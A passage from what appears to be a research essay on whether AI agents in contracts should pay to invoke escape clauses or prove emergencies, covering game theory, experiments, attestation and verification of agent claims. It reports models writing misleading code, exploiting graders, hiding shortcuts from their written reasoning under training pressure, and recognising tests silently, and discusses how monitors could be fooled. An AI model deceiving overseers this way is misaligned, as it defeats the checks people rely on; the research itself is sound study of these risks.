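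Reporting the sensor honestly must therefore be in A's interest, as in Forges's theorem, unless B can check the reading. Suppose B's check accepts a false claim with probability a, and B stops performing if a claim fails the check. In an ordinary period, a false claim gives A 5 if it is accepted and 2 if it is not, while honesty gives A 3. The free clause is therefore safe as long as a is no more than one third. If the check passes 10% of false claims, no fee is needed here, because the risk of losing B's performance is enough to deter A from lying.

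That margin depends on how much A values the relationship. If B's performance is worth v to A, the highest safe false acceptance rate is (v − 2)/v. When v is 2.2, this rate is 9%, so the same check would need a small price on leaving to support it. The penalty also disappears if B has already performed by the time A makes its claim.

B may not be able to read the whole program either. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a belief about the other, which assigns a probability to every program the other party might have submitted. With full transparency, the belief identifies the actual program. With none, it is the same whatever the other party submits. In between, the belief might identify only the family of models the other program belongs to.

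In this model, a party has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that takes any action it likes while looking the same to the other side. If both parties can do this, the equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game, where neither can read the other. In an ordinary period of the running example, neither party would then perform. This depends on whether the information B receives changes with A's conduct, not on how much of it B receives.

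Testing a program without seeing its code often doesn't meet this standard. If B observes A's program only on a set of test cases, A can submit one that behaves well on those cases and cheats elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter cheating only if a program cannot distinguish the tests from the real interaction. Escape clauses are especially hard to test because they govern rare events. A convincing test would need realistic emergencies and ordinary periods in which a false claim looks likely to succeed.

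Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always allows more cooperation in equilibrium. Greater transparency exposes more cheating, but it also changes the information each program acts on, so an agreement that works at one level of transparency might fail at a higher one.

### Threats and incompatible terms

A folk theorem shows that a free clause can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that the parties will end up with one. In the running example with provable types, the deadweight price could be anything from 0 to 3, even though any price above 0 is pure waste.

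Threats widen the range further. Suppose B could also delete some of A's data, lowering A's payoff by 6. A's floor in an emergency would fall from 10 to 4, and B could sustain a price of up to 9 for leaving. If the threatened loss were 7, A's floor would be 3, which equals its payoff from performing in an emergency. An agreement with no exit would then be an equilibrium, and B would never have to carry out the threat. Programs that can read each other can therefore support harsh terms as well as generous ones, and proof of A's hardship does not prevent this. One safeguard is to limit what happens when the parties fail to agree. In Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, the contracts then become void and each player can choose any action.

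The parties also have to settle on the same terms. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are unlikely to choose the same contract without communicating but fairly likely to if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding.

Suppose A's program requires free exit with proof, while B's requires A to pay B 2 for each exit. If each program cooperates only with a program whose text matches its own, they refuse each other from the start. A then loses 1 and B loses 3 in every ordinary period because of a clause that would apply in one period out of twenty. Programs that respond to each other's output would cooperate in ordinary periods and clash only in an emergency. But if each also simulated how the other would act in an emergency,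 to detect a partner that would stop performing, the simulation would reveal the disagreement at once and they might refuse each other again.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) looks for general ways to resolve disagreements between conditional strategies. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible ways of making commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept much of this. They say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency their theorem requires, and they present it as an ideal standard. Their output-judging program reduces the need for developers to coordinate on identical code, but developers must still coordinate on which outcome the programs should aim for.

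## Experiments with people, programs and language models

The models described above assume that parties draw the right inference from silence, make full use of binding promises, and stop lying once it no longer benefits them. People in laboratory experiments do these things only partly. Language models can read one another's code fairly well, but there is little evidence so far that penalties keep them honest.

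### People who can hide the truth but not misstate it

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021), 384 New York University undergraduates played a game with an urn that held one red ball and two blue ones. A sender saw which ball came out and sent a message, and a receiver then guessed the colour. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. A red ball is like a real emergency, because the sender always wants the receiver to believe there is one, and the receiver wants to believe it only when it is true.

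In three of the six versions, the sender could send "red", "blue" or a blank message, whatever the ball's colour. In the other three, the message had to be either true or blank. Before seeing the ball, the sender announced a plan for what to send for each colour. After seeing it, the sender could secretly change the message. The announced plan determined the message 20%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the version.

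The table shows how much the senders revealed in the last ten of 25 rounds, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. The correlation is 1 if the messages always reveal the colour and 0 if they reveal nothing.

| How often the plan binds | Any message: predicted | Any message: observed | True or blank: predicted | True or blank: observed |
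|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The first row is closest to an ordinary escape clause, under which a party makes its claim after learning its situation. In that row, claims that nobody could check were worthless, while verifiable claims revealed nearly everything.

When the sender's plan always binds, verifiability should make no difference. A sender who can send any message does best by sending "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. A receiver who sees "red" then faces even odds and may as well guess red, so the sender wins two thirds of the time instead of one third. A sender limited to true or blank messages can get the same result by sending a blank in place of "red". But in the laboratory, senders revealed more than twice as much when their messages had to be true or blank.

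Fréchette and colleagues trace most of this gap to senders who ignored their power to commit and planned to do whatever would suit them after seeing the ball. When the plan was binding 80% of the time, about 30% of strategies in the free-message version and 33% in the verifiable version were of this kind. With free messages, these senders always sent "red", which told the receiver nothing. With verifiable messages, they showed every red ball and left the message blank for blue, so the receiver could always work out the colour. They therefore disclosed too little in the first version and too much in the second. A statistical model that allows for such senders and for random mistakes reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap under full commitment. The experiment cannot show whether these senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged the receivers.

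This is a reason to ask for proof in an agreement between agents even where the parties can bind themselves in advance, since some may not use that power well. However, the experiment tested an ideal form of proof. The software blocked false messages, so the false acceptance rate was zero and no sender could pay for a favourable guess.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Unravelling, the process by which silence comes to count as an admission, was therefore incomplete. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies in which unravelling also failed for food nutrition labels and restaurant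 hygiene grades.

Feedback may be scarce under an escape clause, because emergencies are rare and B may never learn what a silent A was hiding. A rule that releases A only with proof of an emergency would protect a trusting B, but it would also hold A to the agreement when a real emergency left no record.

### Programs and models that read code

Reading another program's code helps only if the reader understands it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It still scored 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it was following the logic and not just the names. Some weaker models needed to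 reason step by step. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% when it did. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the test programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader. Predicting how a program treats a cooperative partner is also easier than predicting whether it will invent an emergency when it has a good excuse.

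In a second experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs. Each pair of agents met ten times, and their programs played ten rounds at each meeting. Between meetings, each agent saw its opponent's last program and the results so far, then rewrote its own program. The programs could also read each other while they ran. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score. Others also had instructions not to deceive or exploit anyone, and a third group had permission to deceive where it helped, including through misleading code. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player earns one point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

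All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative opponents, which suggests that they took some advantage of these opponents. The paper calls this exploitation moderate, and the deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed the cooperative agents' changes mainly as defences. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code whose main purpose was to mislead.

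The programs used each other's code most at the first meeting. After that, they relied more on how the opponent had behaved, although the agents kept adapting to the programs they had seen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. This weakens the result as evidence about single agreements between strangers, where reading code would matter most because the parties have no history with each other.

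The researchers then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which a type becomes more common whenever it earns more than average. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were stable, so open code did not guarantee that deception would die out.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had language models write programs in response to an opponent's code. Their agents improved each program using its score and the results of software tests. The method worked in several coordination games and a shared foraging task, but players in such tasks have much less reason to deceive each other.

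Duclaux and colleagues simulated partial openness using eight hand-written programs and a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. These included programs that always cooperate or always refuse, and one that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Each program received a signal that removed part of its uncertainty about which program it was facing. It cooperated if the signal made it likely enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. The required probability is the program's level of caution.

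Cooperation appeared abruptly as the signals improved. With caution at 80% and signals about how programs behave, programs refused each other in every equilibrium when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 50%, the threshold was 14%, or 7% if the signals reflected similarities in the code instead of behavior. Programs that demanded certainty cooperated only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

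A counterpart that insists on certainty thus gains nothing from partial openness. A deposit might persuade it to accept some doubt, but these programs had no way to offer one. The exact thresholds depend on which programs are used and on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of certain proofs. If that assumption is false, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but without a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues see the cooperation mainly as a danger, because AI agents meant to check each other might use the same openness to collude.

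### Checks and penalties for false reports

Neither of these Prisoner's Dilemma experiments gives a party a private hardship to report. Research on audits does include private information, but much of it concerns claims for money or about quality rather than requests to leave an agreement. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) simulates false claims for government benefits, with audits that cost $50 each. Total costs were lower with audits than without them at fines of $100, $300 and $500, whatever the mix of applicants. The simulation does not compare audits with a fee for every application, and it cannot show whether real claimants would respond to the fines as its model assumes.

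In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had GPT-4.1 play both a trader and a risk manager. The trader knew whether its proposed trade was a hedge or a speculation and how close the trade came to the firm's limits. In one version, the trader attached specific claims about these facts, which the risk manager could check at random against the truth. In the other, the trader submitted only the trade.

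The risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline trades with claims attached, and at most about 9% of those without. The experiment's rules largely guaranteed this result, because they required the risk manager to reject borderline trades without checkable claims unless the trades were clearly safe. All the borderline trades were within the limits, so the trader had no need to lie about them.

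The test of penalties is more relevant to escape clauses. The researchers varied the trader's gain from an approval and its loss from failing a check. The risk manager checked 30% of proposals, so if a check always catches a lie, a liar is approved 70% of the time and penalized 30%. The table adds the average gain from lying, which leaves out the small cost of writing the claims.

| Gain from approval | Penalty | Average gain from lying | Checks that failed | Approved trades that broke the rules |
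|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 17% | 0.0% |

A trader that cared only about its payoff would lie in the first two cases and stop in the third, but the share of failed checks hardly changed. Even the drop to 17% may be due to chance, since Bańka and Chudziak report 26% elsewhere for what appear to be the same settings as in the first row.

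In the main test, fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules even when the risk manager checked nothing. The researchers interpret the low rate of bad approvals as evidence that random checks deter lying, but the model may have been mostly honest to begin with, or the payoffs in its instructions may have had little effect on its behavior. In either case, the low rate would not show that the penalty worked. The checks in this experiment were also always accurate, and the agents had no history with each other.

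Penalties seem to have more effect when they are part of a model's training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn to exploit flaws in an automated grader. Training with a trusted measure of quality throughout removed this exploitation. Occasional audits with expected fines of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 achieved 17%, 20% and 44% of that improvement, so even the largest fine left more than half of the problem. The models were exploiting a grader rather than making claims to another agent, so these figures do not apply directly to false claims of emergency.

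The trigger for a check also matters. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models report which factors influenced a decision. If factors reported as more important are more likely to be audited, a simulated rational agent leaves factors out. A minimum audit rate that does not depend on the report makes that agent truthful again. Across five language models and four datasets, behaviour shifted in the predicted direction, more clearly in the two strongest models over longer interactions. The paper presents these shifts only as signs of a tendency. Similarly, if B checked only the causes an agent named when asking for release, the agent might report a power cut and omit the maintenance it had skipped.

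Making audits rarer saves money but makes the outcome for each agent less predictable. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replayed the reports of six agents on 200 questions, with audit rates from 5% to 100%. Its payments grow as audits become rarer so that the average stays the same, and at low rates a few agents faced very large payments. If audits are independent, a 5% rate leaves all six agents unaudited in nearly three quarters of cases. The researchers held the reports fixed, so the test does not show whether rare audits deter lying. But it suggests that rare audits could make it even harder to collect from agents with few assets.

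### A test of price against proof

None of these experiments compares letting AI agents pay to leave an agreement with letting them leave by proving an emergency. Bańka and Chudziak come closest, but their trader cannot pay for approval instead of proving its case. Other researchers may have made the comparison under another name, such as auditing or contract enforcement.

Such a test could use the running example. Two language-model agents would play a single period, and only A would know whether it had an emergency. A would gain 10 by suspending its obligation in an emergency and 2 otherwise, and B would lose 4 in either case. The experimenters would tell A that emergencies occur 5% of the time, but stage as many emergencies as ordinary periods and then weight the results to match the 5% rate. An agent with no memory of other runs could not notice the difference.

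Each pair would play under one of the sets of terms below. As before, the check would pass 10% of false claims and fail 5% of true ones. The middle column repeats the joint gains found earlier for an A that claims an emergency whenever it benefits from doing so. The last column is for an A that claims in every emergency and falsely in a fifth of ordinary periods, whatever the terms.

| Terms | Joint gain if A responds to incentives | Joint gain if A ignores them |
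|---|---|---|
| Free exit on A's word | −1.6 | −0.08 |
| Deadweight price of 2 | 0.2 | −0.56 |
| Check, no fee | 0.095 | 0.247 |
| Check, fee of 0.2 for every claim | 0.275 | 0.199 |

A price works only on an agent that responds to it. If A ignores the price, it wastes 2 on each false exit and B still loses 4, so the pair would do better with free exit. A check stops nine false claims in ten even if A ignores incentives, and adding a fee to the check is then wasteful. If r is the share of ordinary periods in which A makes a false claim, the joint gain is 0.2 − 3.8r with the price and 0.275 − 0.38r with the check and fee. False claims therefore reduce the joint gain ten times as much under the price. The price becomes worse than a ban on exit once r passes about 5%.

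Experimenters should therefore mainly measure how r changes with the terms. Testing prices of 1 and 4 would help, because an agent that responds to incentives should always leave when the price is 1 and leave only in emergencies when it is 4. With about 1,000 ordinary periods for each set of terms, the experimenters could estimate the joint gain under the price to within about 0.05 if r were 5%. They would need several models and several wordings of the instructions, since the result could otherwise depend on the peculiarities of one model. They should also compare agents that only read about the payoffs with agents trained on them, as the two may respond very differently to a price.

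Another version could give A evidence for only 80% of its emergencies and let it either prove its case or pay 2 to leave. With perfect checks, this should do better than either proof or the price alone. The experiment would test whether agents pay to leave only when they have a real emergency and no proof, or whether having that option also leads them to leave in ordinary times. In a different version, B could read A's program before agreeing to the terms, which would add private hardship to the experiments on code.

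The experimenters should also vary the frequency of checks separately from the size of penalties, and count what honest claimants lose. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows in theory that a firm prefers severe penalties and few checks if it does not bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm checks more often and punishes less. An experiment that scored only B's payoff would favour terms that are too harsh on an agent with a real emergency.

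## Tests of what code, reasoning and sensor records can prove

In the proposed experiment, the experimenters set the check to pass 10% of false claims. In practice, B would have to build a check from whatever evidence A's agent can supply. Suppose A delivers parcels for B by drone, and A's agent asks to skip an afternoon's deliveries because the wind is too strong. The agent could disclose its code, the reasoning it wrote before making the claim, and the readings from its wind sensor.

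### Which program ran

Disclosed code is useful to B only if A runs it. B can check this through attestation, a cryptographically signed record, produced by hardware, of which software it is running. When a server with secure hardware loads a program, the chip computes a fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. It then signs the fingerprint with a key that the server's owner cannot read. B compares the signed fingerprint with that of the code A disclosed. Attestation is strong evidence but not certain proof, because researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware by tampering with it or by inferring secrets from its timing and power use.

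*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports actual cases of substitution, in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. In the paper's system, a public document lists an agent's parts and the kind of proof each part must supply. Specifying the proof for each part matters because many agents use a language model on another company's servers, where A cannot produce an attestation.

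A can instead supply a Web Proof. A notary joins the encrypted connection between A and the company and certifies the transcript, so B can confirm what the company's server sent. A can still hide passwords and other secrets. Grigor and colleagues found that the overhead was typically less than three times what a direct request uses. For public data such as a price feed, a relay running on secure hardware is often enough and adds less overhead.

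A cryptographic proof of inference would show that a particular neural network produced a particular output, without relying on a notary or a chip. But the proof must cover the network's arithmetic, so it takes more computation as the network grows. A model with 10 billion parameters performs roughly 20 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. The work needed to produce a Web Proof depends instead on the length of the transcript. Grigor and colleagues therefore consider Web Proofs the most practical choice for models on other companies' servers, and suggest cryptographic proofs or secure hardware for agents that run their own models.

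An expensive proof could still be worthwhile for an escape clause, because A needs one only when it claims an emergency. As the running example showed, the proof only has to cost less than the deadweight price it replaces.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show what the program did. Rhodes and Kang (2026) point out in *Proof of Execution* that attested code can still take a series of actions that nobody authorised. Their system therefore keeps a signed record. One component proposes an action, another allows or refuses it, a third carries it out, and a fourth signs an entry for each step. Every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an entry later without breaking the chain. In their example, an agent looks up two weeks of prices for a share. If someone later replaced those prices in the record, the fingerprints would no longer match.

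Keeping such records takes little time or storage. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, it added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of batches of simultaneous tasks. A record of eight steps takes about 1.1 kilobytes. Both researchers work for the company that built the prototype. It ran on a single machine, so the overhead could be higher in a large system.

The record is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Rhodes and Kang try to ensure this by giving the passwords needed for any action only to the component that carries out actions. But an input the designers failed to declare can still be missing from the record. If A could remotely lower the wind speed at which its drone refuses to fly, and the record did not include that setting, the claim would look like an ordinary response to the weather.

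A can also choose which runs to disclose. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so A could run its agent ten times and submit only the run in which the agent judged the wind too strong. The proof for that run would still be genuine. Grigor and colleagues' guarantee covers only the outputs A delivers, and they accept that A may suppress others. A numbered record of every run would reveal the other nine, as long as A could not start the agent outside the recording system.

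### What a tested program will do

A fingerprint identifies a neural network but doesn't show whether it would invent an emergency when keeping the agreement is unprofitable. B can test a copy for this, and attestation can then confirm that A is using the same network. The attestation must also cover the agent's instructions, because A could leave the network unchanged and tell it to report strong wind whenever fuel prices rise.

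Such tests could reduce the need for a price. In the running example, let r again be the share of ordinary periods in which A makes a false claim. If B releases A on its word, the joint gain is 0.3 − 1.9r, which is higher than the 0.2 obtained with a deadweight price of 2 if r is below about 5.3%. If B ran the copy through 56 ordinary periods and it made no false claim, B could be 95% confident that r was below that level. About 300 such runs without a false claim would give B the same confidence that r was below 1%, in which case free exit on A's word would give at least 0.281.

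These figures hold only if the agent cannot tell a test from real use, the condition Duclaux and colleagues identified. Evidence from inside language models suggests that some can tell the difference.

Even a reliable test applies to a program, not to a person or firm that can pay. An agent banned from using an escape clause repeatedly could return as a fresh copy with a new name. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that controls depend on. Without such standards, B has to attach the ban to A's legal identity, which may be impossible if the two agents meet on the open internet.

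### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

A written admission that the wind was manageable would defeat A's claim, but the lack of one is weaker evidence in A's favour. How much weaker depends on how often a model acts for reasons it doesn't write down, and on whether training has rewarded it for leaving them out.

Google accidentally rewarded a model for leaving shortcuts out of its written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. The model learned to discuss shortcuts less but kept taking them, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its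 models write in their reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

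An escape clause that depended on written reasoning would create similar pressure. Suppose A trains its agent to earn as much as possible under the agreement. If the agent invents an emergency and admits this in its reasoning, B refuses the claim and the agent earns less. The claim succeeds if the agent leaves out the admission, so training favours leaving it out, even if nobody at A wants a dishonest agent. A could also create this pressure without training, by trying several models and keeping the one whose claims succeed most often.

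If Google's figures applied to false claims of emergency, a check that rejected every pretext admitted in the reasoning would pass 11.2% of false claims at first and 36.4% after such training. In the running example, the fee needed to deter false claims would rise from 0.22 to 0.73. Even the higher fee is well below the 2 needed with no check, so B would still gain something by reading the reasoning. But where only the fear of losing B's cooperation keeps A honest, the check can pass no more than a third of false claims if it is to work, and 36.4% is slightly too high. The experiment also gives no reason to think the rate would stop there if the training continued.

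An owner might also tell a model what to leave out of its written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control that reasoning. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model, so users could not have known this. B would face the same problem with any new model A chose.

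B could still get some value from A's reasoning by using it only to decide which claims to investigate, and basing release on other evidence. Reasoning that shows no sign of a pretext would then lower A's chance of being investigated, but would not get A released. This gives A less incentive to hide a pretext, but B can remove that incentive entirely only by ignoring the reasoning.

Models may also write down less of their reasoning as they improve, even without this pressure. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent could therefore work out, without writing any of it down, that a false claim would benefit it.

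### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can look for such traces in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent information as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into text using two models. One model describes the activations in words, and the other attempts to reconstruct them from that description alone. The models are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about what the activations represent.

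The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could help the second model reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Nevertheless, the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. For example, they could reveal a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In a test where agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it.

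Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used the tool to audit the model. It found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Such cases can make staged tests of an agent's honesty less reliable. If A's agent can recognise a staged afternoon, 56 honest answers may show only that it behaves well when it suspects a test. B could use the same tool to discard tests that the agent appeared to recognise, but would then depend on the tool detecting all of them.

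Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in everyday use, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also need access to the model's activations, which is difficult to arrange in an agreement between two firms. If A's agent uses a model on another company's servers, neither A nor B can see the activations. That company would have to run the tool and certify the result, and B would have to trust a firm that earns money from A.

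B would also need to know how often the tool clears an agent that is lying. A rate measured in audits may not hold once release depends on the result. Training that rewards successful claims might favour activations that the tool translates into innocent-looking text, just as the penalty in Google's experiment favoured innocent-looking text.

### Whether a sensor reading is true

A wind sensor can contain a key and use it to sign each reading and its time. B can then confirm that the reading came from that sensor and that nobody has changed it since. But if A's staff hold a fan in front of the sensor, it will sign the false reading too.

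A weather service that A does not control would be a better source. A's agent could request the wind speed and attach a Web Proof, so B would not have to contact the service. The claim would then depend on the service's accuracy. Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service behaves as specified, and do not address faulty services or services that collude with A.

Programs on blockchains have long had this problem. A program that pays out crop insurance after a drought cannot observe rainfall, so it needs an outside service, known as an oracle, to supply the figure. Finkbeiner and Almashaqbeh (2025), in *SoK*, survey oracle designs, comparing what each can do and whom its users must trust. They also test oracles already in use.

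Combining several sources reduces dependence on any single one. Suppose A and B agree to accept what most of a group of weather stations report, and each station has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting strong wind on a calm day. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong. The last column adds a 2% chance that something makes all the stations wrong at once.

| Number of stations | Majority wrong if stations fail independently | Majority wrong with a 2% chance of shared failure |
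|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Five independent stations reduce the error by more than 90%. But if the stations can fail together, the error never falls below 2%, no matter how many A and B add. They would do better to replace some stations with other kinds of sources, such as air traffic reports.

Sources that look independent may fail for the same reason. Five websites may republish data from one airport, or five stations may use sensors with the same fault. The emergency can also stop these sources from reporting, just as it can destroy A's own log. If missing readings count as calm weather, A can't prove its case for release in the worst storms, but if they count as strong wind, A can win release by disrupting the stations' connections.

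A and B must also name the stations in advance. If the agreement accepted reports from any three stations in a region with twenty, A could search for three that happened to be wrong. With a 10% error rate at each station, it would find them on 32% of calm days.

Deliberate falsification changes the calculation, because A would corrupt just enough stations to win the vote. A false claim is worth 2 to A in the running example. With five stations, A must corrupt three, so it gains nothing if each costs more than 0.67 to corrupt. That may be enough to protect a single agreement. But if a hundred parties have escape clauses that depend on the same stations, and all would gain from a false report on the same day, their combined gain is 200, and the stations may no longer be secure enough.

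Independent sources exist mainly for public events, such as storms and regional power cuts. A may be the only one able to observe a cracked rotor or a corrupted disk. The evidence is therefore weakest for private breakdowns, the emergencies where a price on leaving does most to encourage maintenance.

### Proof-carrying contracts

Ciliberto and colleagues have the fullest current design for using such evidence in an agreement. The agent runs inside an Airlock, a closed software environment with public code, and the parties use attestation to confirm that the right version is running. The Airlock holds the money, passwords and documents that the contract concerns, and the agent can affect the outside world only through an agreed list of tools.

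Before using a tool, the agent must prove that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the operation. Let D(s, s′) mean that the operation could lead from state s to state s′, including through changes that the agent does not cause. Let C(s′) mean that the clauses hold in state s′. The agent must prove that

D(s, s′) implies C(s′) for every s′,

and must do so for every state s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see. It must also prove that D allows at least one outcome. Otherwise the statement would be trivially true of an operation that the contract does not cover, and the Airlock would have to allow it.

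In the travel contract described earlier, the agency's agent has a budget of €2,000. Once it has committed €900, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,000 stays within the budget, but not that one capped at €1,200 does. Finding a proof may take a lot of computation, but a small program can check it quickly. Prices and bookings may change before the operation begins, so the proof must also cover a stated number of steps that the Airlock may take in that time.

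Some clauses call for a judgement, such as whether a hotel is good enough. For these, the parties agree in advance on an expert, which may be a language model with fixed instructions. In an illustrative session, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks the expert, which scores the hotel 5 out of 10, below the 7 that the contract requires. When the agent asks again, it gets the recorded score instead of a new one. An escape clause could use the same rule to stop an agent from resubmitting a claim over and over until an unreliable check passes it.

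Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under seven assumptions, the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The payment procedure can begin only if the agent has achieved the agreed goal. If the contract has a deadline, either payment or termination begins by then. They also checked the proofs by computer. The table applies the assumptions to the drone.

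| What the parties assume | What this means for the drone |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A faulty proof cannot release A from a delivery |
| The models of the tools cover everything that can happen | The model of the weather tool allows for late, missing and changing readings |
| The Airlock's own steps start the contract correctly and respect its clauses | The Airlock can return B's money at any point where the contract requires it |
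| The Airlock runs as specified | The hardware and its attestation are sound |
| The records match the world | The recorded wind speed is close to the wind speed where the drone would fly |
| The clauses provide the protection that the parties want | The agreed wind limit is the point at which flying becomes unsafe or too costly |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent cannot reach the wind sensor by another route |

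None of these assumptions concerns the agent's intentions. B does not have to read the agent's reasoning or predict how its neural network will behave, because the Airlock checks each action separately. The difficulty lies instead in the records and the clauses. No proof inside the Airlock can show that a wind reading is true, and isolating the agent does not stop A's staff from blowing a fan at the sensor.

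Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties list everything the guarantee depends on. For each condition, they should record whether they have a proof, whether a named party accepts responsibility, whether tests or monitoring reduce the risk, or whether they accept the risk as it is. For instance, a weather service might take responsibility for its readings, while A and B accept the risk that the wind at the station differs from the wind along the route.

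### Events that nobody controls

A contract of this kind cannot guarantee that the drone will deliver by six o'clock, because the wind may prevent it. The parties can guarantee only what the Airlock can always bring about, such as starting a refund to B if the parcel has not arrived by then. For events beyond anyone's control, Ciliberto and colleagues require the model to include each possible outcome and the contract to permit a way to continue or end after each. Before an agent books a flight, its travel contract must therefore provide for a cancellation.

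An escape clause can be one of these permitted ways to continue. A and B could agree that the deadline moves to the next day if three of five named stations record wind above 50 kilometres an hour. The agent would then only have to point to the readings as proof. The standard contract in the paper can end early but cannot pause. To suspend a duty, the parties would have to add a state in which the delivery clause does not apply and a rule for when it applies again. The general definitions appear to allow this.

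In the travel contract, the Airlock checks the records at intervals and ends the contract itself if the visa is refused, so the family gets a refund without making a claim that it could exaggerate. But a family that lost interest in the trip could cause a refusal by giving the consulate bad answers, and the agency would not be paid for its work. A charge on the refund would discourage this, but it would also penalise families who were refused through no fault of their own.

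Because the Airlock holds money before the work starts, it could collect an exit charge even from an agent with no assets of its own, as long as the owner had paid in. The charge could go to the party harmed by the exit, so two firms that could use such an account would have little reason to make each other waste effort. Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits and insurance as ways to share losses when an assumption fails, but leave their design to later work.

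Ciliberto and colleagues propose tests, not yet run, of whether people can write what they mean into contracts, whether agents can find proofs before the proofs expire, and whether the agents still complete useful work at an acceptable cost. The paper covers one agent under one contract, whereas A and B would each have an agent and duties to the other. It leaves agents that share resources, and chains of subcontracts, to a second paper.

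## What happened where treaties, loans and pensions used prices or proof

Nobody has run the proposed experiment with AI agents, but governments, lenders and savers have used escape clauses for years. Trade agreements moved from requiring compensation towards requiring proof, some government loans pause repayments after a storm confirmed by measurements, and US retirement accounts combine a tax on early withdrawal with hardship rules.

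### Trade: from compensation to a test of injury

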